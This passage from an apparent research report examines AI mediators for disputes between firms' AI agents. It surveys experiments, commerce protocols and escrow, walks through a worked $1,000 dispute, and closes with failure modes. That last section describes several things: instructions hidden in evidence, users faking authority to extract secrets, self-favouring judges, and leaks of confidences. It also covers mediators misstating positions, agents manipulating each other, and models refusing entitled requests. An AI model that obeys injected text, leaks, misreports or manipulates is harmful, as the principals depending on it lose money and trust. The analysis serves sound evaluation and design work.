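Most of the proposed mediators were sound. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80% to 89% of them made joint delegation stable, meaning that no player could gain by being the only one to back out. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, mainly because some models often proposed rules that did not work: GPT-4o in both games, Qwen3-30B in one, and GPT-5.2 in the other. But one good proposal was often enough, and outside the Public Goods game, at least one mediator won every agent's approval 70% to 90%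 of the time.

Delegation was the weaker step, as GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not reliably hand their move to the mediator that had won the vote. Tewolde and colleagues used another model to classify the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents most often considered their own payoff and what a rational opponent would do. The cooperation therefore doesn't seem to depend on goodwill, which is encouraging for mediation between agents that work for rival firms.

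Agreeing on a rule was easy in these games partly because the same rule benefited everyone. But in a dispute, the choice of procedure can favour one side. A supplier with a weak case would prefer a mediator that never examines the original file, while the buyer would want the file examined.

### Why this is not mediation in the human sense

An ordinary mediator can only suggest terms. Tewolde and colleagues point out that neither talking beforehand nor a third party's recommendations can solve social dilemmas, because defecting remains the best choice afterwards. If a human mediator advised both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate, either could get 3 points by ignoring the advice while the other followed it.

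Every player in *CoopEval* also knew all the payoffs, so there was no private information for the mediator to learn. In the $1,000 dispute, by contrast, private information can block a settlement, and a delegation mediator does not help with that problem.

The players in these games also don't interpret past events differently. Nobody claims that a file arrived corrupt or that a job was done badly, so there is no case to evaluate and no blame to assign. If a player defected in an earlier round, the record shows it.

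The result is more relevant to what happens after a settlement. If the supplier agrees to send a corrected file and the buyer agrees to withdraw its claim, each might have an incentive to take what it is owed without delivering its own part. A platform could hold the file and the signed withdrawal, then release both or neither, much like the rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The two agents would still have to agree on terms first.

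### Models that play human disputants

In other experiments, the third party does behave like an ordinary mediator, but the disputing models play human parties. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, built a system called AgentMediation from 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. They used it to simulate more than 14,000 mediations. The parties state their claims, the mediator receives the established facts and proposes a solution, and they all discuss it until the parties agree, refuse or run out of rounds.

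Each simulated party has one of five conflict styles, such as competing, avoiding or accommodating. The mediator works with or without a tool for looking up the law. A mediation succeeds if every party accepts the final proposal. The parties also rate their own satisfaction, and a language model judges how far they agreed and how likely they are to end up in court.

Legal experts compared simulated and human versions of 20 disputes on 18 points, and on most points they usually rated the two versions equal. Many of the points concerned form, such as whether the mediator introduced itself and guided who spoke when. On how effectively the parties communicated, the experts preferred the simulation in half of the disputes and the human version in 5%. If simulated disputants communicate better than real ones, they may also be easier to mediate.

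Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, used a language model to turn 972 real cases from published books on mediation into dialogues that keep to the recorded facts and the relevant law. The dialogues contain 11 mediation strategies and are labelled with each party's attitude as it moves through four stages. The labels let the researchers measure how far a mediator shifts the parties, as well as whether they settle. To test a new mediator, they have language models play the parties and another model judge the progress.

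One limitation is that the cases come from books that teach mediation, which probably favour cases that went well. Some of the strategies also rely on relationships that software lacks, so they would have little effect on a supplier's agent. In one example, the mediator reminds a man that the other party helped him when he was in dire need. In another, the mediator suggests bringing in a close friend of one of the parties.

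Simulated people are weak evidence about real people because they have nothing at stake and their stubbornness comes from an instruction that stays the same throughout. The models playing them may also have learned from their training data how mediations are supposed to go. Chen and colleagues report that their results match established theories, including group polarization, in which discussion makes opinions more extreme. But a model trained on descriptions of group polarization might reproduce it even if real disputants would not. In the refund scenario of *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, a language model playing the buyer reached an impasse far more often than people do.

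Experiments with simulated people are not much better as evidence about commercial agents. A model playing an angry neighbour has been told to be angry, whereas a firm's agent has been told to recover money and has a spending limit and perhaps access to the firm's records. Calming the simulated neighbour shows only that one model can persuade another to drop an assigned role.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

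One simulation does include a group without a mediator, which is needed to answer the question. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used six exercises from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, in which several parties negotiate over several issues. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties, each with its own private ranking of the options. The mediator could speak whenever it chose but could not impose anything.

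Liu and colleagues compared a simple mediator, a diagnostic mediator and no mediator. The simple mediator had brief instructions on when and how to step in. The diagnostic mediator first looked for specific problems, such as a misunderstanding or a flare-up of anger, then chose a strategy to match. Another model scored how closely the parties agreed on a scale of 0 to 100. The table shows how many points the score rose between the first ten turns and the last ten.

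| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Simple mediator | Diagnostic mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding hard topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

Compared with no mediator, the diagnostic mediator added almost four points with accommodating parties and about as many with competing ones, but it did about four points worse with parties that avoided hard topics. Averaged over all four styles, agreement rose by 13.6 points without a mediator, 13.1 with the simple one and 14.5 with the diagnostic one. Each figure in the table comes from only 30 conversations, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

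If the mediator did hinder parties that avoided hard topics, it may have intervened too often. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt a consensus that is already forming, although accommodating parties were not hindered. The design may also have contributed, because the parties lost a turn whenever the mediator spoke. The length of a conversation depended only on the number of parties and issues, so parties with an active mediator had fewer turns to negotiate.

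Another result casts doubt on the common practice of evaluating AI mediators by observers' ratings. A language model rated the quality of each intervention, and its ratings had almost no relation to whether agreement then improved (the correlation was 0.01). Agreement often fell immediately after a highly rated message. Liu and colleagues think that some parties were too entrenched to respond, and that good mediators sometimes bring hidden disagreements into the open. A message that observers rate highly may therefore not bring the parties closer to agreement, yet several of the favourable results for AI mediators between people rest on such ratings.

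*ProMediate* doesn't report how many negotiations ended in a deal or what the terms were worth to each party. The AI parties were also playing the roles of people, so the experiment is at best an indirect test of mediation between agents.

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) has AI agents act as AI agents that compete for resources on a power grid and may keep some of their objectives private. The study compares direct negotiation, structured mediation and a fixed procedure by measuring how far each outcome is from what the agents wanted and from a central compromise. The conflict is about how to share resources in future, though, so the agents don't have to settle who was at fault for a failed deal.

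No one seems to have published an experiment that measures how often language-model agents with different principals settle a dispute over a past transaction with a non-binding mediator. Yang and Nyarko used confidential interviews with people, but no one seems to have tried them with a pair of agents at an impasse.

Such an experiment would not be hard to run. The trading environment Bergemann and colleagues built already records each side's limit and separates binding offers from talk. Researchers could replace the sale with a dispute, narrow the gap between the limits and let a mediator send private messages to each agent. If agents settled 80% of the time on their own, about 900 disputes with a mediator and 900 without would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85%. Researchers should also keep the cases in which no deal would benefit both sides. A mediator that raised the settlement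 rate in those cases would be persuading agents to accept terms their principals should refuse.

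## What a mediator between deployed agents would need

The evidence from field studies, game theory, experiments and wars suggests that an AI mediator would need seven things before firms could rely on it to settle disputes between their agents:

1. authority for each agent to settle, or a quick way to get its principal's approval
2. access to what each principal really wants, beyond the claim itself
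3. confidentiality for what each side reports
4. a record of the job that both sides can check
5. a rule that the mediator's operator cannot quietly change
6. the consent of both sides to its appointment
7. a way to enforce the terms

Some of these requirements have better support than others. Research on human representatives supports the first two. A negotiator who cannot make commitments for its principal, or does not know what the principal wants, has little to offer. The case for a fixed rule comes mostly from game theory, with some support from lab experiments. Consent is part of what defines mediation.

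No existing system provides all seven. Companies and institutions have built or proposed several, mostly to record deals between agents or to rule on them.

### Authority to settle

Permission to buy something does not usually include permission to give up a claim about it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records permission in signed statements called mandates. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds. A Cart Mandate shows that the user approved a particular purchase, an Intent Mandate lets the agent buy within stated limits while the user is away, and a Payment Mandate shows payment companies that an agent took part. In the $1,000 dispute over customer records, a mandate could prove that the buyer's agent had permission to spend $1,000 on data cleaning, but it would not show whether the agent may accept a $550 refund and drop the claim.

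A software permission doesn't settle the legal question either. FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem* warns against confusing the limits that software can encode, such as spending ceilings, with legal authority. If an agent exceeds its authority, a court might ask whether the customer approved the act afterwards, according to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code*. Lawyers call such approval ratification too, but it repairs a mistake. In mediation, it is safer for the agent to accept terms only on condition that its principal agrees.

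Firms can write an agent's authority to settle into its instructions. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) advises payment providers and merchants to specify which transactions an agent may make, up to what amount, and how much discretion it has where the user gave no instruction, and to add approval checkpoints for riskier transactions. A supplier could do the same for settlements by letting its agent refund up to $450 without approval and naming a person who must approve anything higher. In a purchase example in Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, the buyer's agent may sign commitments of up to $10,000, so a $25,000 commitment goes to a person.

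An agent's authority can also go out of date. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) tested software on seven actions that were valid at first. After a change in something like the price, the stock or the agent's spending limit, the software blocked all seven until it had made a fresh decision. A mediator should likewise check each agent's authority both at the start and when the agents sign.

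*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes an Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol in which an agent can flag a problem, but only its principal, or a delegate such as a compliance team, can file a dispute. For transactions of up to $1,000 that go to an AI panel, the principal has 72 hours to file. The agents could try mediation during those 72 hours, before anyone files.

### What each principal wants, told in confidence

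A spending limit shows only what an agent may do. To find a trade, a mediator would need a short brief from each side on what its principal cares about. The buyer's brief might cover how much a corrected file would be worth, how soon the buyer needs it and whether it wants to use the supplier again. An agent told only to recover the full fee could not write this brief, so the mediator might have to ask the principal a question or two. Neither AP2's mandates nor the purchasing limits in the Legal Context Protocol example contain this information.

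The principals will not give a mediator private information unless it can keep that information from the other side, but most systems for agent commerce aim to make information easier to share. Eberhardt and Habiba ran into this problem with Talea, which stores the messages between companies' agents as signed records using the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. Anyone who can reach one of the protocol's relays can read everything that relay carries, and deleting a record does not remove the copies that others have kept.

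In the airline example, three hotels must not see one another's terms, so the shared record becomes three private exchanges, and only the airline can see all three. A mediator would be in the airline's position, so it would need a private store for each side's reports, separate from the shared record of the job.

Access controls cannot hide everything. Eberhardt and Habiba designed a gate that lets an agent send only fixed messages approved in advance. The gate cannot limit what a counter-offer gives away, because the offered price depends on the other offers. A mediator's proposal has the same weakness if the mediator calculates it from the two sides' secret limits. This is one reason to base the proposal on evidence that both sides can see.

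### A record that both sides can check

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs arbitrations and other dispute services, launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 with the technology company Integra Ledger. The protocol records the terms of a deal. A seller publishes its terms at a standard web address, and the buyer's agent downloads them and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. The fingerprint goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree about the terms, either can recompute the fingerprint from its own copy and compare it with the one in the payment record. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* stresses that the protocol proves what the parties agreed but does not make the agreement enforceable.

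Fingerprints are useful partly because AI has made documents easy to fake. Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association, says in the association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that she worries more about fake documents than fake videos, since almost every dispute depends on a document. According to the same page, the protocol does not solve problems with agents' authority.

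To decide whether the supplier did the job properly, a mediator needs the job log as well as the terms, and some way to judge how far to trust each log entry. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a scale for this. An agent's unsigned account of its own work ranks lowest, followed by a signed account. Statements by outside witnesses and receipts from disinterested systems come next, with neither ranked above the other. Certified output from secure hardware ranks higher, and mathematical proof ranks highest.

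A verifier's verdict is only as strong as the weakest evidence it relied on. The parties set a minimum grade in advance, and verdicts below it do not count. In the $1,000 dispute, the supplier's own note that the data arrived corrupt would rank near the bottom. A receipt from an independent storage company, with a fingerprint of the file as the supplier received it, would rank higher. If that fingerprint matched the buyer's original, the file had not changed on the way, and the mediator could open the original to see whether it was corrupt from the start. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that even strong evidence can lead to a wrong verdict.

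### A fixed rule and the consent of both sides

The contract could include a fingerprint of the mediator's rule, which would cover the mediator's instructions, model version and formula for proposals. If the operator published a different rule after a dispute began, the new rule's fingerprint would not match the one in the contract. Stone's draft similarly lets a principal replace its dispute policy at any time, but not for transactions already under way.

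A fingerprint proves which rule the operator published, but the operator could have run a different one. Secure hardware that certifies which program it is running would partly solve this problem. It would help less if the operator rented its model from another company, which might update the model without notice.

The mediator could also publish a fingerprint of each confidential report, a short code computed from its contents, when the report arrives. An auditor could later use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed the report, and the other side would learn nothing from it. The report would need random characters added first, because otherwise the other side could work out a dollar figure in the report by trying amounts until the fingerprint matched.

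Consent is easiest to get before anything has gone wrong. The seller could name a mediator in the optional dispute resolution field of its Legal Context Protocol file. A draft of the protocol, *The Standard*, requires only a link to the seller's terms. In the worked example, the buyer's agent compares the seller's chosen method with its own list of acceptable ones. The list contains the rules of three dispute institutions and does not mention mediation, but a buyer could add a mediator it trusts. The seller still chooses first, so a buyer with no other supplier may have to accept a mediator it would not have picked.

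Stone's draft avoids this problem by drawing arbitrators at random from a pool named in advance, in a way that outsiders can check. But SwarmSync, the company Stone works for, chooses the pool. Drawing from a list that both principals had approved would be closer to the consent that mediation requires, and either side would also have to be free to leave.

### Making the payment happen

Escrow is the simplest way to enforce a settlement for money. Under the Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues propose, the customer's fee goes into escrow before the work starts. An evaluator then checks the result against the criteria in the contract, and the escrow either pays the supplier or refunds the customer. With the $1,000 already in escrow, the buyer would not depend on the supplier having the cash to pay.

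The standard's escrow has only two actions for the fee, release and refund, so it could not carry out a $550 settlement without a third. RAILS and Stone's draft both allow partial payments. But Stone's draft has no message for terms the parties agree on themselves, so an arbitrator would have to issue their settlement as a ruling. Human arbitrators do something similar when they record a settlement as a "consent award".

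RAILS also treats each payment as provisional until the appeal period ends, which works only if the payment system can reverse payments. The same delay would help with a settlement that included a corrected file, because the buyer could check the file before the supplier got the rest of the money.

Without escrow, the winner might have to go to court. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises a paper by McCormack and the law professor David Hoffman. They expect courts to apply doctrines not designed for AI agents, with costly and unpredictable results. A lawsuit over $550 would rarely be worth the expense. The Singapore Convention might not help either, since it defines a mediator as a third person and it is unclear whether software qualifies.

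### Do any of these systems mediate?

The closest match on paper is an earlier proposal with a similar name, *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), which lists mediation among the methods it supports. But its sequence of messages runs from a claim and a response through evidence to a panel's award. It has no step in which a mediator takes a confidential report or makes a proposal that the parties can refuse.

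The American Arbitration Association also has a system that drafts rulings, called the AI Arbitrator. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) describes it as a tool for two-party construction cases with only documents as evidence. According to Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026), the system reads the submissions, identifies the issues and drafts an award for review.

Scaling Trust, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is at an earlier stage. In Kairos.fm's *Unbrokered Agent Coordination w/ Alex Obadia* (2026), the programme's director discusses the research and infrastructure that agents would need to deal with each other securely, including when their interests differ. Judging by the episode's title, the aim may be for agents to coordinate without a go-between.

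| System | Role | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Records permission to pay | Published specification |
| Legal Context Protocol | Records the terms of a deal | Specification and sample code available since June 2026 |
| Talea | Records messages between companies' agents | Runs in a test environment; the commercial parts are designs |
| Agentic Risk Standard | Holds money while an evaluator adjudicates | Open-source code, tested in simulation |
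| RAILS | Adjudicates | Written specification |
| Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (Stone) | Adjudicates | Draft, due to expire in March 2027 |
| Agentic Dispute Protocol (Kotecha) | Adjudicates, with mediation as a listed option | Draft expired in April 2026, though Kotecha's company says it runs the protocol |
| AI Arbitrator | Drafts rulings for review | Launched for some construction disputes |
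| Scaling Trust | Supports research | Under way |

The Legal Context Protocol has the widest backing. Its founding contributors include Google, IBM and the payments company Circle, according to Cejvan (2026), in *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*. However, their support at launch doesn't show that the protocol is being used.

None of these systems mediates between agents. Adri, the commercial AI mediator for small claims, mediates between people. Developers may have started with adjudication because it always ends in an instruction that a payment system can carry out, while mediation may end with no agreement.

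### The $1,000 dispute from start to finish

Suppose the contract names a mediator and includes a fingerprint of its rule, and the $1,000 is in escrow. Arbitration would still cost each side $200. The buyer thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, so it wants at least $550. The supplier thinks the buyer's chance is 25%, so it has told its agent to refund at most $450, and the agents have reached an impasse.

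The mediator first takes a confidential report from each agent, covering its evidence, its principal's priorities and the limits of its authority. The supplier's agent reports that the input data were corrupt and it cannot refund more than $450 without approval. The mediator treats the $450 as a limit on the agent, not on the supplier. Otherwise, it might give up on a settlement that the supplier would approve.

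Next, the mediator checks the job log. A receipt from the storage company shows that the supplier received exactly the file that the buyer sent, and the file opens normally, so the supplier's main defence fails. But the log also shows that the buyer never specified a date format, and many of the unusable records have dates in the wrong format. The mediator sends these findings to both agents at the same time.

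Each side has now received some bad news. The buyer lowers its estimate to 70% and would accept $500. The supplier raises its estimate of the buyer's chance to 40% and would pay up to $600. The gap between their estimates has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 30, below the 40-point maximum for a deal.

The mediator estimates that the buyer has a 55% chance of winning. Its published rule is to multiply this chance by the $1,000 at stake, so it proposes $550. At those odds, the buyer could expect to receive $350 from arbitration after costs and the supplier could expect to pay $750, so settling at $550 would save each of them $200.

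The formula doesn't use either side's secret limit, so neither side can move the price by misstating it. The mediator makes only one proposal, and each agent answers in confidence. If the case really will go to arbitration without a settlement, an agent does best to accept any proposal that is better for it than arbitration.

Because it is this simple, the mediator will miss some deals. If the supplier would pay at most $530, it would refuse $550, even though any payment from $500 to $530 would suit both sides. A mediator that split the difference between the two sides' reported limits could find that deal, but only if both sides reported honestly.

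The buyer's agent accepts $550, which is within its authority. The supplier's agent cannot go above $450 alone, but $550 is less than the $600 the supplier can now expect to lose in arbitration. The agent therefore sends the supplier the proposal, the findings from the log and the comparison with arbitration. The supplier set the $450 limit when it thought the buyer had a 25% chance of winning. At 40%, the same calculation gives $600, so the supplier has good reason to approve the settlement.

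The principal has 24 hours to accept or reject the proposal. It cannot ask for different terms, so the buyer's agent has no reason to hold anything back. Silence counts as refusal, because a principal should not lose more money than its agent had authority to commit just because it missed a message. In Stone's draft, by contrast, a buyer's silence about finished work releases the payment.

The mediator always waits the full 24 hours before announcing the result, even when nobody needs approval, so the buyer learns nothing about the $450 limit from the wait. If the supplier refused, the buyer would hear only that there was no settlement. The supplier approves, and the escrow pays $550 to the buyer and the remaining $450 to the supplier. By its own estimate, each side is $50 better off than it would have been in arbitration.

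The revised estimates are the least certain part of this procedure. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the models became more confident as they heard more of the other side's case. Evidence from a log may persuade an agent more than an opponent's argument, but nobody has tested this in a dispute between agents. If the buyer's estimate stayed at 75% and the supplier's at 25%, the buyer would only just accept $550 and the supplier would refuse it.

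### When a fixed rule or cheap arbitration would be better

Mediation has to save more than it costs. Suppose mediating a dispute costs $40 in total and arbitrating it costs $400. Mediation then pays for itself if it settles more than one in ten of the disputes that would otherwise go to arbitration. If arbitration also costs $40, a mediator would have to settle every dispute just to break even.

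Stone's draft would make arbitration about that cheap. An AI panel would aim to rule on a $1,000 claim within four hours. The buyer would pay a $100 filing fee and get all of it back if it won, or half if it lost but had brought new evidence. A buyer with new evidence and a 70% chance of winning would lose an average of only $15 in fees, so it would want at least $685 to settle. If the supplier pays no fee and puts the buyer's chance at 40%, it will offer at most $400. They could settle only if their estimates were within 1.5 percentage points of each other, though they would gain little by settling.

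This assumes that the panel is accurate and that preparing a case costs nothing. A cheap but careless panel wastes little money in any one dispute, because its errors mostly transfer money to the wrong party. Over thousands of disputes, though, it would reward suppliers who do poor work. Mediation would then also be useful for avoiding the panel.

A fixed rule is better still when a machine can check what happened. Stone's draft keeps such disputes away from arbitrators. For example, if an agent acted after its authority had expired, software can confirm this from the records and direct the payment. The data-cleaning contract could have promised a refund proportional to the share of records that failed a format test. If 55% failed, the buyer would get $550 within seconds, and nobody would have to estimate the odds in arbitration.

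However, the rule is only as good as the test, and a file can pass every format check and still be full of wrong addresses. Stone reports that about 40% of cases in decentralised arbitration are about an unclear specification rather than whether something happened. Stone also says that companies such as eBay and Upwork can resolve at most 60% to 95% of disputes automatically. Even if these figures are rough, many disputes would still need somebody's judgement.

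A ruling is also more useful than a settlement when many disputes raise the same question. If one software fault had damaged 500 customers' files, a public ruling could establish who was responsible, while 500 confidential settlements might keep future customers from learning about the fault.

Mediation is most useful when arbitration is expensive, the evidence is weak or the two sides want different things. RAILS closes a case without a decision if the evidence remains too weak, but two parties who cannot prove their case can still agree to split the fee. A ruling under Stone's draft can only release, refund or divide the money, so it cannot combine a smaller refund with a corrected file.

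A contract can combine all three methods. It could apply the automatic test first, allow a day or two for mediation if either side objects to the result, and then send the case to arbitration. As in human mediation, the arbitrator should be separate from the mediator, and should be able to see the job log but not the confidential reports.

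## How an AI mediator between agents could fail

The procedure for the $1,000 dispute depends on a mediator that weighs evidence fairly, keeps secrets and reports each side's position accurately. Language models have fallen short on all three in tests, though mostly when acting as judges, assistants or negotiators. The table shows how closely the tests for each failure resemble mediation.

| Failure | Closest evidence | Seen in a mediator? |
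|---|---|---|
| Favouring a party built on the same model | Models that judge answers | No |
| Swaying to the more insistent or fluent party | Models that judge answers; an AI that prepares people for mediation | Partly |
| Obeying instructions hidden in a submission | Shared assistants whose users lie about their authority | No |
| Leaking confidences | Shared assistants and coordinators | No |
| Misstating a side's position | Assistants that schedule meetings | No |
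| Relying on false reports | People who report to a computer mediator | Yes, with human parties |
| Serving the agents or the platform | Interviews with human mediators | Predicted |
| Helping the parties at outsiders' expense | Surveys of threats to agent commerce | Predicted |
| Repeating one error in many disputes | Models that judge answers | No |

### Favouring a party on the same model

If the mediator and the buyer's agent run on the same company's model, the mediator may find the buyer's submission more convincing because it reads like the mediator's own writing.

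*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of favouritism in AI judges. Models from four open-weight families chose between pairs of answers 9,312 times. No judge saw its own answers, but some answers came from another model in its family. An answer got about 55% support from judges in its own family and 48% from other judges. The difference averaged 6.7 percentage points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Familiarity seems to explain much of it. Text from a judge's own family was roughly twice as predictable to it, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

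A bias of that size could matter if it carried over to a mediator's estimate of the odds. In the $1,000 dispute, the mediator put the buyer's chance at 55% and proposed $550. Adding 6.7 points would raise the proposal to $617, above the supplier's $600 limit, so the deal would fail. Adding 3.4 points would raise it to $584. The supplier would accept that and overpay by $34, so the smaller bias would be harder to notice.

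The four families are older models, and the pattern does not always hold. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, while a Qwen judge was harsher on its own. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did.

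Hiding which model wrote each submission removed only about 8% of the bias in the medical test. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier work in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, so a model may favour its own text even when it isn't told who wrote it. Rewriting both submissions as plain lists of facts might help more, although the model that writes the lists could favour one side. A panel of models from different families would reduce the bias, but Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of panel changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

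Firms may also respond by buying agents built on the mediator's model. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes research across 24 occupations, which found that AI evaluators favoured job applications written by models from their own family, regardless of quality. Applicants who know this have a reason to use the employer's model, and disputants would have the same reason to use the mediator's.

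### Swaying to the insistent or fluent party

Language models are more likely to accept a conflicting answer when it comes as a user's reply than when they see both answers side by side. Kim and Khashabi (2025) found this in *Challenging the Evaluator*, which had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and then showed each a conflicting answer from another model. Detailed reasoning swayed the models even when its conclusion was wrong, and casual objections swayed them more than formal critiques.

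A mediator talks with each side, and these models were weaker in conversation. An agent can also repeat an objection 50 times without tiring. Some direct evidence of this weakness comes from mediation, where the AI that Bergen and Kraus used to prepare students agreed with the students too readily.

Fluency is harder to separate from the merits, because a good case is easier to argue well. To separate them, Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeal cases on which the judges had disagreed. They had several models write arguments of varying quality for each side, then had other models decide the cases based on those arguments. The facts and the law stayed the same, so if the verdict changed with the advocate, the advocacy must have been the cause. The same design would work for testing mediators.

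One remedy is to have one model talk to the parties and another estimate the odds. The second model would read both final submissions, kept to equal length, side by side and have no further contact with either party.

An AI mediator's verdict may also depend on which submission comes first. When Awuni and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers, the AI judges changed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs. Random choices would have changed in only about half. Averaging the two orders cancels a simple preference for first place, but it turns many verdicts into ties. Letting several models debate may not help either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that a model with a dominant tone can pull the others towards a poor verdict, so each model should give its estimate before it sees the others'.

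Parties could also game a published rule. If they know the mediator's instructions and can rent the same model, either could test hundreds of drafts on a private copy and submit the one that gets the most favorable estimate. Keeping the instructions secret would make this harder, but then the parties could not check that the mediator followed its rule.

### Instructions hidden in a submission

A language model receives both its instructions and the parties' evidence as text. A dishonest party could therefore include text in its evidence that the mediator mistakes for an instruction. In the $1,000 dispute, even the customer records are a risk, because both sides have handled the file and the mediator has to open it.

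*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, points out that an evaluator whose verdict releases money from escrow is a new target for attack. A mediator is less exposed in one respect, because the parties can refuse its terms. But it also holds both sides' secrets, which they can't protect by refusing.

The closest measurement concerns open lies rather than hidden text. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as assistants shared by several people. Some of the simulated users tried to get confidential information by claiming authority they did not have or by role-playing. Privacy scores ranged from 77 to 100 out of 100. GPT-5.2 scored 100 for privacy but only 61 for helping users entitled to the information. GLM-5.3 did well on both, with 98 and 93. A mediator that protects itself by refusing most requests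 would be of little use.

Yang and colleagues describe defences that separate trusted instructions from other text or move permission checks outside the model. For example, an ordinary program could block the model from sending the supplier's limit to the buyer. But no such check can stop a party from submitting a false document, because evidence has to be able to change the mediator's conclusions.

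### Leaking what a party said in confidence

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems that serve several colleagues keep each person's information from the others. In one arrangement, each user had an agent, and all messages between agents went through a coordinator, much as they would through a mediator. The test covered eight models and 265 workplace scenarios, with firm instructions to protect privacy.

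In three runs, between 10.8% and 25% of the facts that a user should not have seen reached that user's side at least once. The figure was 13.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 16.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The users were cooperative and had no conflicting goals. Leaks might be more common in a dispute, where each side wants the other's secrets.

Leaks also depended on how relevant a fact seemed. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone, it wrongly included only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 42.9% of off-limits facts that looked relevant. Few facts are more relevant to a settlement than a party's reservation value, such as the most a supplier would pay, so it may be the kind of secret a model is most likely to reveal.

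A single short test can miss privacy leaks. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first conversation round to 91.1 in the tenth. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), counting leaks over five runs instead of one raised the leak rate by roughly 4 to 19 percentage points. Making models better at recognising sensitive content may not be enough to prevent leaks. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites research in which models recognised such content 98% of the time but still leaked it in about a third of interactions.

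Filters that check what a model passes on reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's use of off-limits facts from 24.8% to 6%, but the share of necessary facts it gathered fell from 97% to 78% at best. A filtered mediator might drop the buyer's Friday deadline along with its lowest price. Withholding the limits from the mediator entirely is safer, and the fixed formula in the $1,000 dispute does not need them. But a mediator with no information about priorities cannot suggest a corrected file in exchange for a smaller refund.

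Agents can leak secrets to each other even without a mediator. Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025), in *MAGPIE*, simulated 200 negotiations in which agents had explicit instructions about what to keep private. GPT-5 revealed at least part of 25% of this information, and Gemini 2.5 Pro part of 50.7%. Most of these leaks were hints, and full disclosures made up 5% and 10.2%.

An operator could test whether the mediator leaks confidential information by running the same dispute many times and switching only the supplier's secret limit between, say, $450 and $600. Another model would then read what the buyer's agent received and guess which limit applied. If it guesses right clearly more than half the time, the mediator is leaking information about the limit.

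### False statements by the mediator and to it

A mediator may misstate one side's position to get a deal. A mediator whose only goal is agreement has a reason to do this, so a rational party would not believe it. A model could also do it by mistake, for example by telling the buyer that the supplier "will pay $550" when the supplier's agent had said it needed approval.

Yang and colleagues saw similar mistakes when models had to find a meeting time that suited several people. GLM-5.3, the best of the 26 models, succeeded 80% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 69%. In some failures, the model made a proposal that contradicted what a participant had said or assumed availability nobody had mentioned. Llama 3 70B, an older model, announced a consensus although one participant had an explicit conflict.

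The mediator could avoid some of these errors by forwarding the exact words each side has approved. That would not prevent errors in its own remarks, such as "their evidence looks strong", or in claims it bases on a confidential report. The party that hears such a claim cannot check it, so an auditor with access to both sides' reports would have to compare the mediator's messages with those reports afterwards.

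The parties may also lie to the mediator, as some students did to the computer mediator in the experiment by Casella and colleagues. The closest figure for language models comes from Juneja and colleagues, who found manipulation by Gemini 2.5 Pro in 38.2% of cases. Agents might lie to a mediator more or less often than this, because those agents dealt with each other directly and manipulation includes more than lying.

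A mediator can ignore claims that it cannot verify, or use a rule that rewards honesty. Neither works well for priorities, because only the buyer knows how much the Friday deadline matters to it. Asking each side to divide 100 points among the issues, as the sellers did in the refund experiment, would discourage exaggeration, because a buyer that puts 80 points on the deadline has only 20 left for the money and may get a smaller refund. The buyer could still misstate its priorities, especially if it can guess what the supplier wants.

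### Bad outcomes behind a high settlement rate

A mediator can settle nearly every dispute and still serve the principals badly. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, presented at the FAccT conference, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators about their work. The researchers then used difficult cases from the interviews to imagine three AI assistants for mediators, which they did not build or test. They concluded that such an assistant has to decide whose values come first: the lead mediator's, a co-mediator's, the parties', the host institution's or the paying client's. They do not rank these five, because any choice would go against at least one of them.

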